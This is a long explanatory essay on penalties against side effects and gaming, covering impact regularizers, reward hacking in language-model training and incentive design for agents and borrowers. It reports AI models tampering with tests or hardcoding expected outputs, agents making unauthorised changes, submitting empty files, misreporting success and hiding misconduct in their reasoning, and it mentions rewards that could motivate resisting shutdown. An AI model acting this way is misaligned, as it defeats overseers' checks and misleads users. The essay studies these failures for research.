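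The results show that the method can work in a world with billions of states, but not that it works reliably. Turner and colleagues tested each system on the levels it had trained on, usually eight, and side effects tended to increase with more levels. In separate runs on the easier building task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, rather than 28%. Using four or eight auxiliary goals also gave worse results than using one, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds.

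### Is doing nothing a safe baseline?

For a car on a motorway, doing nothing is likely to end in a crash. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans raise this as a basic objection to both kinds of inaction baseline in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). Krakovna and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that on a winding road, the stepwise baseline contains a crash at every moment, so a self-driving car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee inside, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better default, such as following the road, would solve this case, but someone would have to write one for every kind of task, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

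In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline doesn't have to be safe. It is meant to represent what happens by default, so that the system has no reason to interfere with events it didn't cause. This is a good answer for the sushi, but it doesn't help with the coffee, because the car itself spills it.

They also argue against the stepwise baseline they favoured a year earlier. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door. The robot is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. From then on, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and shutting it doesn't cancel the first one. A baseline that runs from the start of the episode has the vase intact, so the robot has a reason to shut the door.

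So the inaction baseline encourages the robot to shut the door, but also to break the vase it was supposed to save, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. Krakovna and colleagues suggested keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the robot for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalties for other side effects, and that continuing rewards give the system a reason to resist shutdown. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal model to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and preventing the system from undoing those but not its other effects. The robot could then shut the door but not break the vase, though they haven't extended the method to tasks without a single goal.

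### Harmless, harmful and wanted effects

A penalty on the size of an effect applies whether the effect is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each tonne of waste. Two reactions give the same output, but one releases a tonne of toxic waste and the other releases three tonnes of oxygen. The system chooses the toxic reaction at any penalty weight λ above zero, unless λ is so high that the system shuts the plant down. Without the penalty, it would have no reason to prefer either reaction.

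Attainable utility can avoid this if the designer chooses auxiliary goals that toxic waste would interfere with and oxygen would not. Lindner and colleagues accept this but point out that the designer must then specify what is valuable, which the original reward failed to do. I think this is the most serious objection, because more computing power wouldn't remove it. Random goals may protect things useful for many purposes, such as machinery and open doors, but there is little reason to expect them to protect something that matters only to people.

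Small actions can also have large effects that nobody minds. If a robot's movements eventually change the weather, the world after almost any action differs greatly from the baseline. A high λ then stops the robot from moving, and a λ low enough to let it work may also let it do harm. The problem gets worse as the system gets better at predicting consequences. One proposed remedy is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, rather than two exact sequences of events. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did this.

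The choice of λ, the weight on the penalty, is also disputed. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the system does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of suitable values may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the system from doing nothing to doing harm. In SafeLife, a final λ of 0.1 worked, 0.5 made the system more cautious, and at higher values it eventually stopped moving. That range looks manageable, but the SafeLife researchers could count the side effects as they adjusted λ.

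### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents, which can send emails, edit files and run commands, have made the problem more practical. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility to these agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with overseers, such as smaller models, that score each proposed action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between these scores and those of a cautious default action, and λ rises after bad outcomes and falls after good ones. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records unethical behaviour, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward. It filters an agent's actions as the agent works, without retraining it. Since a high enough λ always selects the default action, the method's guarantee is only useful where that action is safe, which is the same problem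 as in the car example.

Most other work measures side effects or blocks them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the question of side effects to relative reachability, but observes that researchers working on language-model agents have mostly asked it when evaluating finished systems. Other programs check each action before the agent carries it out, and some block actions that are hard to reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classifying agents' actions by how reversible they are.

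*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports how often eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes. The 201 tasks involved email, calendars and support tickets, and each came with a list of permitted changes. The models went beyond the list in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked for clarification first. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate for successful runs was 4.1%. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%, although all of them completed most tasks. A list of permitted changes avoids the difficulties of an inaction baseline, but people have to write a new list for every task.

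Penalties can also make these agents overcautious. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) compares matched tasks in which one agent asks another for a favour, with and without a penalty for harm. When agents faced the penalty and received repeated feedback about harm, some found safer ways to help, such as granting narrower permissions. Others made no change, in one case even though the favour was harmless.

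Developers also train against particular side effects. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (2026), a coding model, earlier versions were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. During training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. Such a reward needs no general baseline or deviation measure, but it covers only a side effect the developers had already noticed.

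## What happens when language models are trained against penalties?

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then usually train it by reinforcement learning, using a score for each answer as the reward. For some tasks, the score comes from a fixed check, such as running tests on code the model wrote. For others, it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer.

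Neither kind of score captures everything developers want, so they often subtract penalties. A length penalty discourages padding. A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the output close to the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably. Developers can also penalise wrong answers, to stop the model guessing, or penalise reward hacking if they can detect it. In the experiments below, these penalties mostly reduced the behaviour they measured. The results depended on the size of the penalty and how well developers could detect the behaviour. Sometimes a different problem replaced the original one.

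### Length

Padding helps when extra words can raise the score but can't lower it. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to watch a video and list the emotions that the person in it shows. Their scoring method treats synonyms as the same emotion, so writing "glad" where human annotators wrote "happy" doesn't lower the score. But repeating an emotion in other words didn't lower it either, and every new word was another chance to match the annotators' list, so the model learned to write long lists.

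Lian and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks when the model lists more words than the annotators did. They tried three versions. In the table, y is the number of words from the annotators and o is the number from the model:

| Penalty | Factor when o is larger than y | 6 words instead of 3 | 12 words instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1/(o − y + 1) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
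| Medium | y/o | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Loose | log y / log o | 0.61 | 0.44 |

If the annotators chose three words, a fourth word is worth adding under the strict version only if it more than doubles the score. Under the medium version, it has to raise the score by more than a third, and under the loose version by more than about a quarter.

All three versions of the penalty stopped the long lists. The model scored 68.4 on the benchmark without a penalty, 68.1 with the loose version, 67.8 with the medium one and 67.6 with the strict one. The real loss in performance is probably even smaller, because the benchmark uses the same kind of score that long lists inflate, so some of the 68.4 may have come from padding. Lian and colleagues advise against the strict version, which they found also degraded the reward during training.

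The loose version is sometimes harsher than the other two. If the annotators chose a single word, log y is zero, so the formula as printed cancels the whole reward when the model adds a second word, while the other two versions would only halve it.

### Distance from the starting model

When developers train against a reward model, they commonly maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is a weight β times the new model's distance from the starting model. This distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the starting model to write a given answer, averaged over the new model's answers. It is large when the new model often writes things that the starting model almost never wrote.

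In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward model. They treat the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, and its answers may be no better than the starting model's.

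It can do this by answering normally nearly all the time and very occasionally writing something that the reward model enormously overrates. Suppose the new model writes an answer overrated by at least t in a share 10/t of cases, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The distance depends on how rare such answers were in the starting model. The table compares power-law errors, which exceed t with probability 1/t², and exponential errors, which exceed t with probability e^−t:

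| Answer overrated by at least | How often the new model writes one | Distance, power-law errors | Distance, exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With power-law errors, the model can make the distance arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and more extreme answers, so no value of β makes the penalty outweigh the gain from the trick. With exponential errors, the distance stays near 10, so a large enough β makes the penalty outweigh the gain. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, answers keep improving as the penalty is relaxed.

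Some developers adjust β during training to hold the model's distance from the starting model at a fixed value. Kwa and colleagues think that with heavy-tailed errors, this would probably leave answers hardly better than the starting model's. A model that already earns a lot from extreme answers gains more by making them more extreme than by improving its ordinary ones, so quality would decline first.

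They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat, an open language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. A model that wrote the best example 1% of the time would have added 13 to the distance but only about 0.02 to its average reward. The failure they had proved possible therefore didn't seem to be a risk with these reward models. They caution that light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, light-tailed errors, and that errors in practice are probably related to quality.

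Since then, many developers have moved to rewards that a program can check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes these as now the standard. A test that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure can't overrate anything by 1,000, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case. But the experiments with coding models show that ordinary reward hacking still occurs with bounded rewards.

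### Wrong answers

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is why models still state plausible falsehoods after developers have tried to train them not to. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

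Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Each knows 60 of the answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model admits when it doesn't know and scores 60. The other always guesses, and on average it scores 68 and makes 32 false statements. Developers who select the model with the higher score will usually get the one that misleads its users more.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is how confident the model should be before it answers. An answer that is right with probability p then earns an average of

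p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and the model that always guesses scores 36 instead of 68, while the other still scores 60. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. For a threshold of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

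Researchers call such falsehoods hallucinations and already have special tests for them, but Kalai and colleagues don't expect these tests to make much difference while the main tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions, admitting ignorance may score lower than giving a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

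They therefore want the main benchmarks to adopt the penalty and state the threshold in each question, as some national exams do. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model does best when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low, so no model is best overall unless it is always right. If the question states the threshold, a model can adjust its caution to match.

The penalty leads the model to decline some questions it would have answered wrongly, but a large penalty may make it decline too often. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that is 85% sure should decline to answer, though many users would want its answer. The rule also relies on the model's confidence being accurate. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 80% sure. At a threshold of 0.75, it will answer those questions and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

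Training on the penalised score should discourage such answers, but Kalai and colleagues support this with arithmetic and a survey of benchmarks rather than a training experiment. They also show that scoring isn't the only cause of false statements, since some arise while a model is still only learning to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear just once, they expect the model to state at least a fifth of birthdays wrongly, because birthdays follow no pattern that it could use to work them out.

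### Penalising a detected hack

Developers have caught coding models tampering with the tests that decide their reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this behavior in a number game, where it can be measured exactly. The player must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives a file with the puzzle and a file with the code that checks the solution, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, or it can change the target or rewrite the checking code so that anything passes. It earns its reward if the returned test passes. The researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle, and count a pass with a wrong answer as a hack.

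Researchers trained eight small open models directly on this reward, and only two learned to hack. They then added a common first step, fine-tuning the models on solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these were hacks. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, hacked in 96% of its attempts.

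They tested penalties on that model. An honest solution still earned 1 and a failure 0, but a hack earned 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. The share of puzzles the model solved honestly recovered and kept improving.

This is more than one would expect from the size of the penalties. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned 0.25 and an honest failure earned zero, so a model that couldn't solve a puzzle still had an incentive to cheat.

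The training method suggests an explanation. It compares eight attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose two attempts are honest solutions, three are hacks and three are failures:

| Penalty p | Reward for a hack | Group average | Effect of training on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.53 | reinforced |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | reinforced |
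| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.34 | discouraged |

If five attempts are honest solutions, two are hacks and one is a failure, the average reward at a penalty of 0.25 is 0.81. A hack earns only 0.75, so even the smallest penalty discourages hacking. Training can reduce hacking even when a hack earns more than a failure, as long as the model finds enough honest solutions to raise the average above the hack's reward. On puzzles that the model never solves honestly, any hack that earns something is still above average.

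Khalifa and colleagues also tried telling the model not to touch the tests. This stopped hacking faster than the penalties did, but it badly hurt the model's performance on the puzzles. The model ended up solving about 40% of them with a mild instruction and none with a stricter one that threatened to invalidate its solution.

In another approach, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the hack is possible and will pass the test, then remove that sentence when people use the model. The idea is that the model learns to hack when someone has pointed out the loophole, rather than whenever it receives a puzzle. In Countdown-Code, the model hacked in nearly 100% of attempts during training but almost never once the sentence was removed.

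Inoculation seems to limit hacking after training as well as a penalty does. But with inoculation, the share of puzzles the model really solved fell early in training and only partly recovered, while under the penalties it kept rising. Perhaps a model that rewrites the test nearly every time gets little practice at arithmetic. An advantage of inoculation is that nobody needs to detect each hack during training, though the developers had to know the loophole already to write this version of the prompt.

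The penalties also reduced hacking on tasks not used in training. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of apparently successful answers that exploited the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty grew. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, the share fell from 14% to 3%. A language model classified the answers, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

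These are good results for penalties, but detection was unusually easy. In Countdown-Code, a model can't hack without editing the puzzle or the test, so a simple comparison of the files catches every case. A penalty on edited files would not apply to a program that leaves the files unchanged and recognises the test inputs. The penalty results also come from a single model.

### How large does the penalty have to be?

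Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, penalised that kind of program. They trained Qwen3-8B, another open model, on programming problems with tests that it could see but not edit. It could write a real solution, or it could print the expected outputs for the inputs in the tests. A detector gave each attempt a score ψ (psi) from 0 to 1 for how much it resembled a shortcut, and the model received

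R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails.

A cheating program that passes earns 1 − λψ_c, where ψ_c is its detector score. An honest program that fails earns −λψ_f, where ψ_f is its own score. Cheating therefore pays better than failing honestly whenever

λ(ψ_c − ψ_f) < 1

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1. If λ is below 1, a detected cheat beats an honest failure even with a perfect detector. If λ is 1, a perfect detector makes the two equal, but with any other detector, cheating still comes out ahead.

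In the runs where λ was 0.5, the detector gave cheating programs an average score of 0.88 and failing programs 0.16. A cheating program that passed therefore earned 0.56, and a failing one earned −0.08. If λ had been 2 and the scores the same, the cheating program would have earned −0.76 and the failing one −0.32.

Jiang and colleagues trained the model for 120 steps at a time and tested it on 60 other problems. An evaluating model, GPT-5.4, decided which of the passing programs were cheats:

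| λ | Cheats, as a share of passing programs | Honest passes, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82–91% | 5–8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 2–3% | 29–32% |
| 10 | 1–5% | 27–31% |

Every run, with or without the detector, also had a penalty on distance from the starting model, which was not enough to prevent cheating. The detector penalty also made honest passes several times as common. Honest programs can still be incorrect, though, and only 16–17% of attempts under the larger detector penalties were honest and also passed a set of hidden tests, compared with 3–6% without the detector penalty.

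The inequality compares cheating with failure, so we can't use it to predict how often the model will cheat when it could also succeed honestly. With a λ of 1, cheating on the test problems fell to zero after further training, even though a cheat still earned slightly more than a failure. With another detector and the same λ, about half of the passing programs were still cheats. With a λ of 0.5, the first detector did worse than the second even though it penalized cheats more, and Jiang and colleagues can't explain why.

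The zero also may not extend to problems that no honest program can pass. Training for the runs at a λ of 1 or less included such problems, whose visible tests required a wrong answer, and cheating remained the best choice on them. The 60 test problems all had correct tests, so the model may have stopped cheating only where it could succeed honestly.

A large λ also multiplies the detector's mistakes. At a λ of 10, honest code that the detector scores at 0.2 loses 2 points, twice what it earns by passing. Something close to this happened late in the 120-step runs, when the second detector's penalty on honest passing programs averaged 1.99 points, compared with 0.05 for the first detector's.

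When Jiang and colleagues continued ten pairs of these runs, the two detectors led to very different results:

| Training step | Empty files, first detector | Empty files, second detector | Honest passes, first detector | Honest passes, second detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 26% | 41% | 24% | 18.5% |
| 240 | 17% | 74% | 27% | 7% |
| 360 | 21% | 90% | 22% | 2% |

By step 360, the second detector's penalty had eliminated cheating, but the model was submitting an empty file in 90% of attempts. The penalty had made not trying score better than trying, just as the robot scored better by jumping into a pit than by taking the long walk to the goal. Runs varied widely, and one submitted empty files in only 20% of attempts.

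The penalty weight λ must be large enough that cheating earns less than failing honestly, but small enough that honest code earns more than an empty file. If the detector's scores for cheating, honest failure, honest code and an empty file are ψ_c, ψ_f, ψ_h and ψ_e, λ must lie between 1/(ψ_c − ψ_f) and 1/(ψ_h − ψ_e). With a detector that gives cheats 0.9, honest code 0.2 and everything else 0.1, λ must be between 1.25 and 10. A better detector widens the range. When Jiang and colleagues refitted the second detector on more complete labels, cheating stayed rare at a λ of 10, and honest passes still made up 26% of attempts late in training.

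### Penalties written during training

Developers can't write a penalty for a habit they haven't noticed, so Baldo and colleagues had a language model look for bad habits during training. They tested the method, called Dynalize, on a model that played a counsellor, writing the next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward came from a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists.

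Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent replies and their scores, looked for flaws that seemed to raise the reward model's scores, and proposed penalties. The system added at most one penalty at a time, and dropped a penalty when no reply in a batch triggered it. A third model checked every reply against the current list, and the reply lost 0.5 points of reward for each penalty that applied.

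Baldo and colleagues judged the results independently with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays the patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. They trained for 200 steps with and without the penalties. Without the penalties, the reward kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then averaged 3.39 over the last part of training. With them, the reward was slightly lower, at 0.92 instead of 1.00, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84. A similar test on short stories gave 60.8 out of 100 with penalties and 56.0 without.

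The model that proposed the penalties also served as MindEval's judge, so it might have favoured replies that avoided the flaws it had listed. Two other judges rated the same conversations and found gaps at least as large, so this bias probably doesn't explain the result. About half of the gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural, unrepetitive language. The penalties described flaws in this area most often. The rating for this criterion rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73.

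Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it rose in the same way at first, despite the other penalties already in force, and came under control only after the list included a penalty that explicitly covered it. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect the problem of most replies beginning that way.

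The list reached 20 penalties over the run, including ones against asking several questions at once and against explaining the science behind an exercise that the patient only needed to try. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, and the system removed their penalties. The most common habits became much less frequent but persisted until the end. In the story-writing test, the system added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, dropped it, and had to add it again at step 45.

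By the end of the counselling run without penalties, more than 90% of replies had at least one of the listed flaws, and the average reply had more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. This comparison favours the method because it uses the same list and checking model as the training. MindEval is better evidence that the replies improved.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They made about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the listed flaws and the other had at least one, added them to the original set of roughly 30,000, and trained a new reward model. The MindEval score still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, but most of the flaws were different, because the model now exploited errors that the new pairs hadn't removed. Training on several turns of conversation, so that the reward model could see earlier replies,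 didn't prevent the decline either.

Habits can also spread to the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In the story-writing run without penalties, the reward model scored only the stories, yet the share of reasoning texts that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%. Penalising a model's written reasoning can remove signs of misconduct from the text while the misconduct continues.

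### When the target conflicts with the rules

People also give targets to models that have finished training, for example by telling a coding agent to make every test pass. An agent that can't do this honestly must either miss the target or break a rule. Zhong and colleagues (2025) built ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. According to Khalifa and colleagues, leading models cheated in up to 76% of cases on the benchmark's realistic versions.

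Models cheated much less often where they could succeed honestly. When Khalifa and colleagues collected the number-game solutions from o4-mini, they told it that it would earn a reward only if the test passed, but they did not suggest cheating. They noticed that it occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution.

The wording of a goal can greatly affect how often a model takes shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that its only goal was to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and that a program that printed the expected outputs would count as a success. Before any further training, the model took shortcuts in about 22% of attempts on 125 problems. When they removed this permission and asked it only to make the tests pass, the rate on the same problems was about 1%.

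A program that prints the expected outputs after someone has said that this counts as success is arguably following its instructions rather than gaming them. The model in the HackTrace runs without a detector penalty had been given this permission, so its high cheating rates show how it behaves when reward and instructions both favour cheating. They don't show how often the same training would produce cheating under an ordinary request. The comparison does suggest a simple precaution when setting an agent a target, which is to avoid wording that implies that only the number matters.

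## Which designs reduce gaming?

Careful wording takes little effort, but a principal who rewards a number usually also has to make that number harder to game. Some remedies suit only one kind of scheme. Examples include capping the credits a plant can claim, paying less for the easily measured part of a job, and replacing a penalty weight with a stated limit. Others are giving a robot rewards for progress that cancel out if it turns back, and adding penalties during training as a model develops unwanted behaviors. Some other remedies suit almost any scheme, though researchers have tested only a few of these outside theory and simulation.

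### Several independent checks

A false claim that gets past one check may fail another. If each of K checks catches a false claim with probability s, and their errors are unrelated, all of them miss it with probability

(1 − s)^K

Three independent checks that each catch half of all false claims together miss 12.5% (0.5³). A single check that caught 90% would do slightly better, so combining checks makes most sense when a very good one is unavailable or too expensive.

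If three independent checks each catch half of false claims, one in eight still passes, so an agent that faces no penalty will try every false claim. Suppose a false claim earns g if it passes and incurs a fine f if it fails. With one check, the fine must be at least g to make lying unprofitable, but with three it only needs to be g/7, because on average seven false claims fail for each one that passes.

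The formula depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. Suppose that 40% of false claims are of a kind that none of the three checks can detect, and that each check catches five-sixths of the rest. Each still catches half of all false claims, so tests of the checks one at a time would give the same result as before. Together they miss

0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³ ≈ 40.3%

and adding more checks can never bring this below 40%. Agents can make matters worse by learning which claims get through. If they stop making any other kind of false claim, the three checks catch nothing.

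*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) uses the formula as an upper limit on gaming by AI agents that keep a memory and an account over many tasks. Su assumes that the penalty for a detected false claim at least cancels the gain, and warns that the checks are no longer independent if the agent can influence which ones it faces.

Su's simulation offers little support for using several measures of success instead of one. Without verification or a bonus, 33.3% of the simulated agent's claims of success were false. Su's full system reduced the share to 11.5%, and replacing the review's several measures with a single one raised it only to 11.7%. Two of the review's measures are speed and cost, which are poor evidence of whether a claim is true. Removing verification raised the share only to 13.7%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system. The agent probably had fewer failures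 to misreport, since it now succeeded in 81% of tasks instead of 54%. Su also ran 240 trials with real language models, but no group had more than 1.7% false claims, which was too few to test the checks.

The best field example is Jacob and Levitt's search for cheating in Chicago's schools. The search combined two signs of cheating that are only weakly related in honest classes.

Extra checks also reject more honest claims. If a claim has to pass three independent checks, and each wrongly rejects 5% of honest claims, about 14% of honest ones fail.

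### Random and undisclosed criteria

A principal can also make agents uncertain about what will be rewarded. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) model this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* with two tasks, where only the agent knows which is easier for them. If both tasks pay equally, the agent tends to concentrate on the easier one.

Suppose a teacher has 10 hours to divide between reading and maths, and the school will toss a coin at the end of the year to decide which subject to pay for. If the school pays 1 unit for each hour spent on that subject, spending all 10 hours on maths earns either 10 or nothing, while spending 5 on each earns 5 for certain. A teacher who dislikes risk will divide the time fairly evenly, even if maths is slightly easier to teach. A teacher who doesn't mind risk, or who finds maths much easier, may still gamble on maths.

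In a theoretical model, Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that leaving the agent uncertain about how a scheme rewards each task produces more balanced effort than a transparent scheme, but exposes the agent to more risk for the same amount of work. Uncertainty works best when the principal needs both tasks done and the agent has only a weak preference between them.

Secrecy can also backfire if the principal can check very little. Lazear (2006) makes this argument in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Suppose the police can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and a driver caught speeding on a patrolled mile pays 50. If drivers don't know where the patrols are, each mile of speeding carries an expected fine of 5:

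| Value of speeding for a mile | Drivers obey if patrols are secret | Drivers obey if patrols are announced |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | on all 100 miles | on 10 miles |
| 8 | nowhere | on 10 miles |

Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. When pupils learn easily, a school does better to keep the exam topics secret, so that they study everything. Pupils who find learning very hard may give up if any topic could be tested, and announcing the topics at least gets them to learn those.

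People also tend to discover the criteria used to judge them. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) repeat a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. An earlier version of their study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), cites research on Chilean fish vendors in which stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered species could help them learn how the rule worked and get round it.

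Disclosing a formula can make it easier to game. The 2020 version also cites research from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

Secret criteria are unfair to people who can't find out what others already know, and they give honest agents no guidance. A borrower who doesn't know why a lender refused a loan can't correct a mistake in the data or become more creditworthy. Björkegren and colleagues similarly object that random rules stop people from knowing how the principal will judge them. European data-protection law also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, which limits how much an organisation can hide.

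### Setting the rule with the response in mind

Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true credit score is at least 50. A loan is worth 10 to any applicant, and faking each extra point costs 1. If the pass mark is 50, applicants with true scores between 40 and 50 will fake enough points to pass. Raising the mark to 60 makes faking worthwhile only for people whose true score is above 50, so the lender approves the people it wanted. However, an applicant with a true score of 55 now has to fake 5 points to get a loan the lender always meant to offer, and is rejected if they refuse to cheat.

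Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after a paper of that name by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016). The principal commits to the rule that will work best once agents have responded to it. According to Björkegren and colleagues' summary of the paper, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for certain kinds of manipulation cost.

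*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies the idea to an AI agent that reports how likely a proposed action is to succeed. The agent scores higher for accurate reports but also benefits from being allowed to act, so it has an incentive to exaggerate. Under one common scoring rule, an agent that believes the probability is p but reports r scores (r − p)² lower on average than if it had reported p.

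If permission is worth 0.09 on that scale, and the principal wants to approve any action with at least a 50% chance of success, it should approve reports of 80% or more. An agent that believes the chance is 50% loses 0.3² = 0.09 by reporting 80%. An agent that believes it is 60% loses only 0.04, so it exaggerates and gets permission, as the principal wants. An agent that believes it is 45% would lose about 0.12, so it reports honestly and doesn't get permission.

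Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a threshold works for every scoring rule under which honesty earns the highest expected score, whatever the distribution of agents' beliefs. The principal makes the right decisions but can no longer take the reports literally, because agents whose beliefs are anywhere from 50% to 80% all report 80%. If permission is worth more than 0.25 in this example, no threshold works, because an agent whose belief is just below 50% would gain even if it had to report 100%.

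The principal also has to know how much the agent values permission. If agents differ in this, or in how easily they can fake, no single threshold separates the qualified from the unqualified. In the lending example, if some applicants can fake a point for half the usual cost, they can reach a pass mark of 60 with a true score of 40. Raising the mark to 70 excludes applicants with that score, but it also excludes anyone who faces the usual cost and has a true score below 60.

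A principal that uses several measures can rely less on those that are easy to fake. Suppose a rule gives weight β to some behaviour, and changing that behaviour by Δ units costs a person ½cΔ². The person will change it by β/c units, which raises their score by β²/c, the same squared-weight bias that Hennessy and Goodhart found. If c is the same for everyone, the principal can subtract the inflation. If c varies, scores partly reflect how easily each person can fake the behaviour, and the principal should put less weight on it.

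Björkegren and colleagues turn this into a method for fitting a prediction rule. A standard method chooses the baseline α and the weight β that minimise the average of (y − α − βx)², where y is the right decision and x is the person's natural behaviour. Their method replaces x with x + β/c, the behaviour they expect once the rule is in force.

In a simulation chosen to show how badly manipulation can damage a rule, the standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and 4,198 after people responded to it. The robust rule's error was about 7 in both cases, so the standard rule would have been far better if nobody had tried to game it.

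The robust method also needs estimates of the cost of faking, which may be wrong. In a similar simulation in the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues set the estimated costs at twice the real ones and ignored how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another. The method's error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, still far below the standard rule's 3,961. A rough allowance for gaming may be much better than none, at least where gaming is severe.

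### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight then tested the method on people. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including calls, texts and the apps they opened. Digital lenders in Kenya collect similar data to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income or intelligence.

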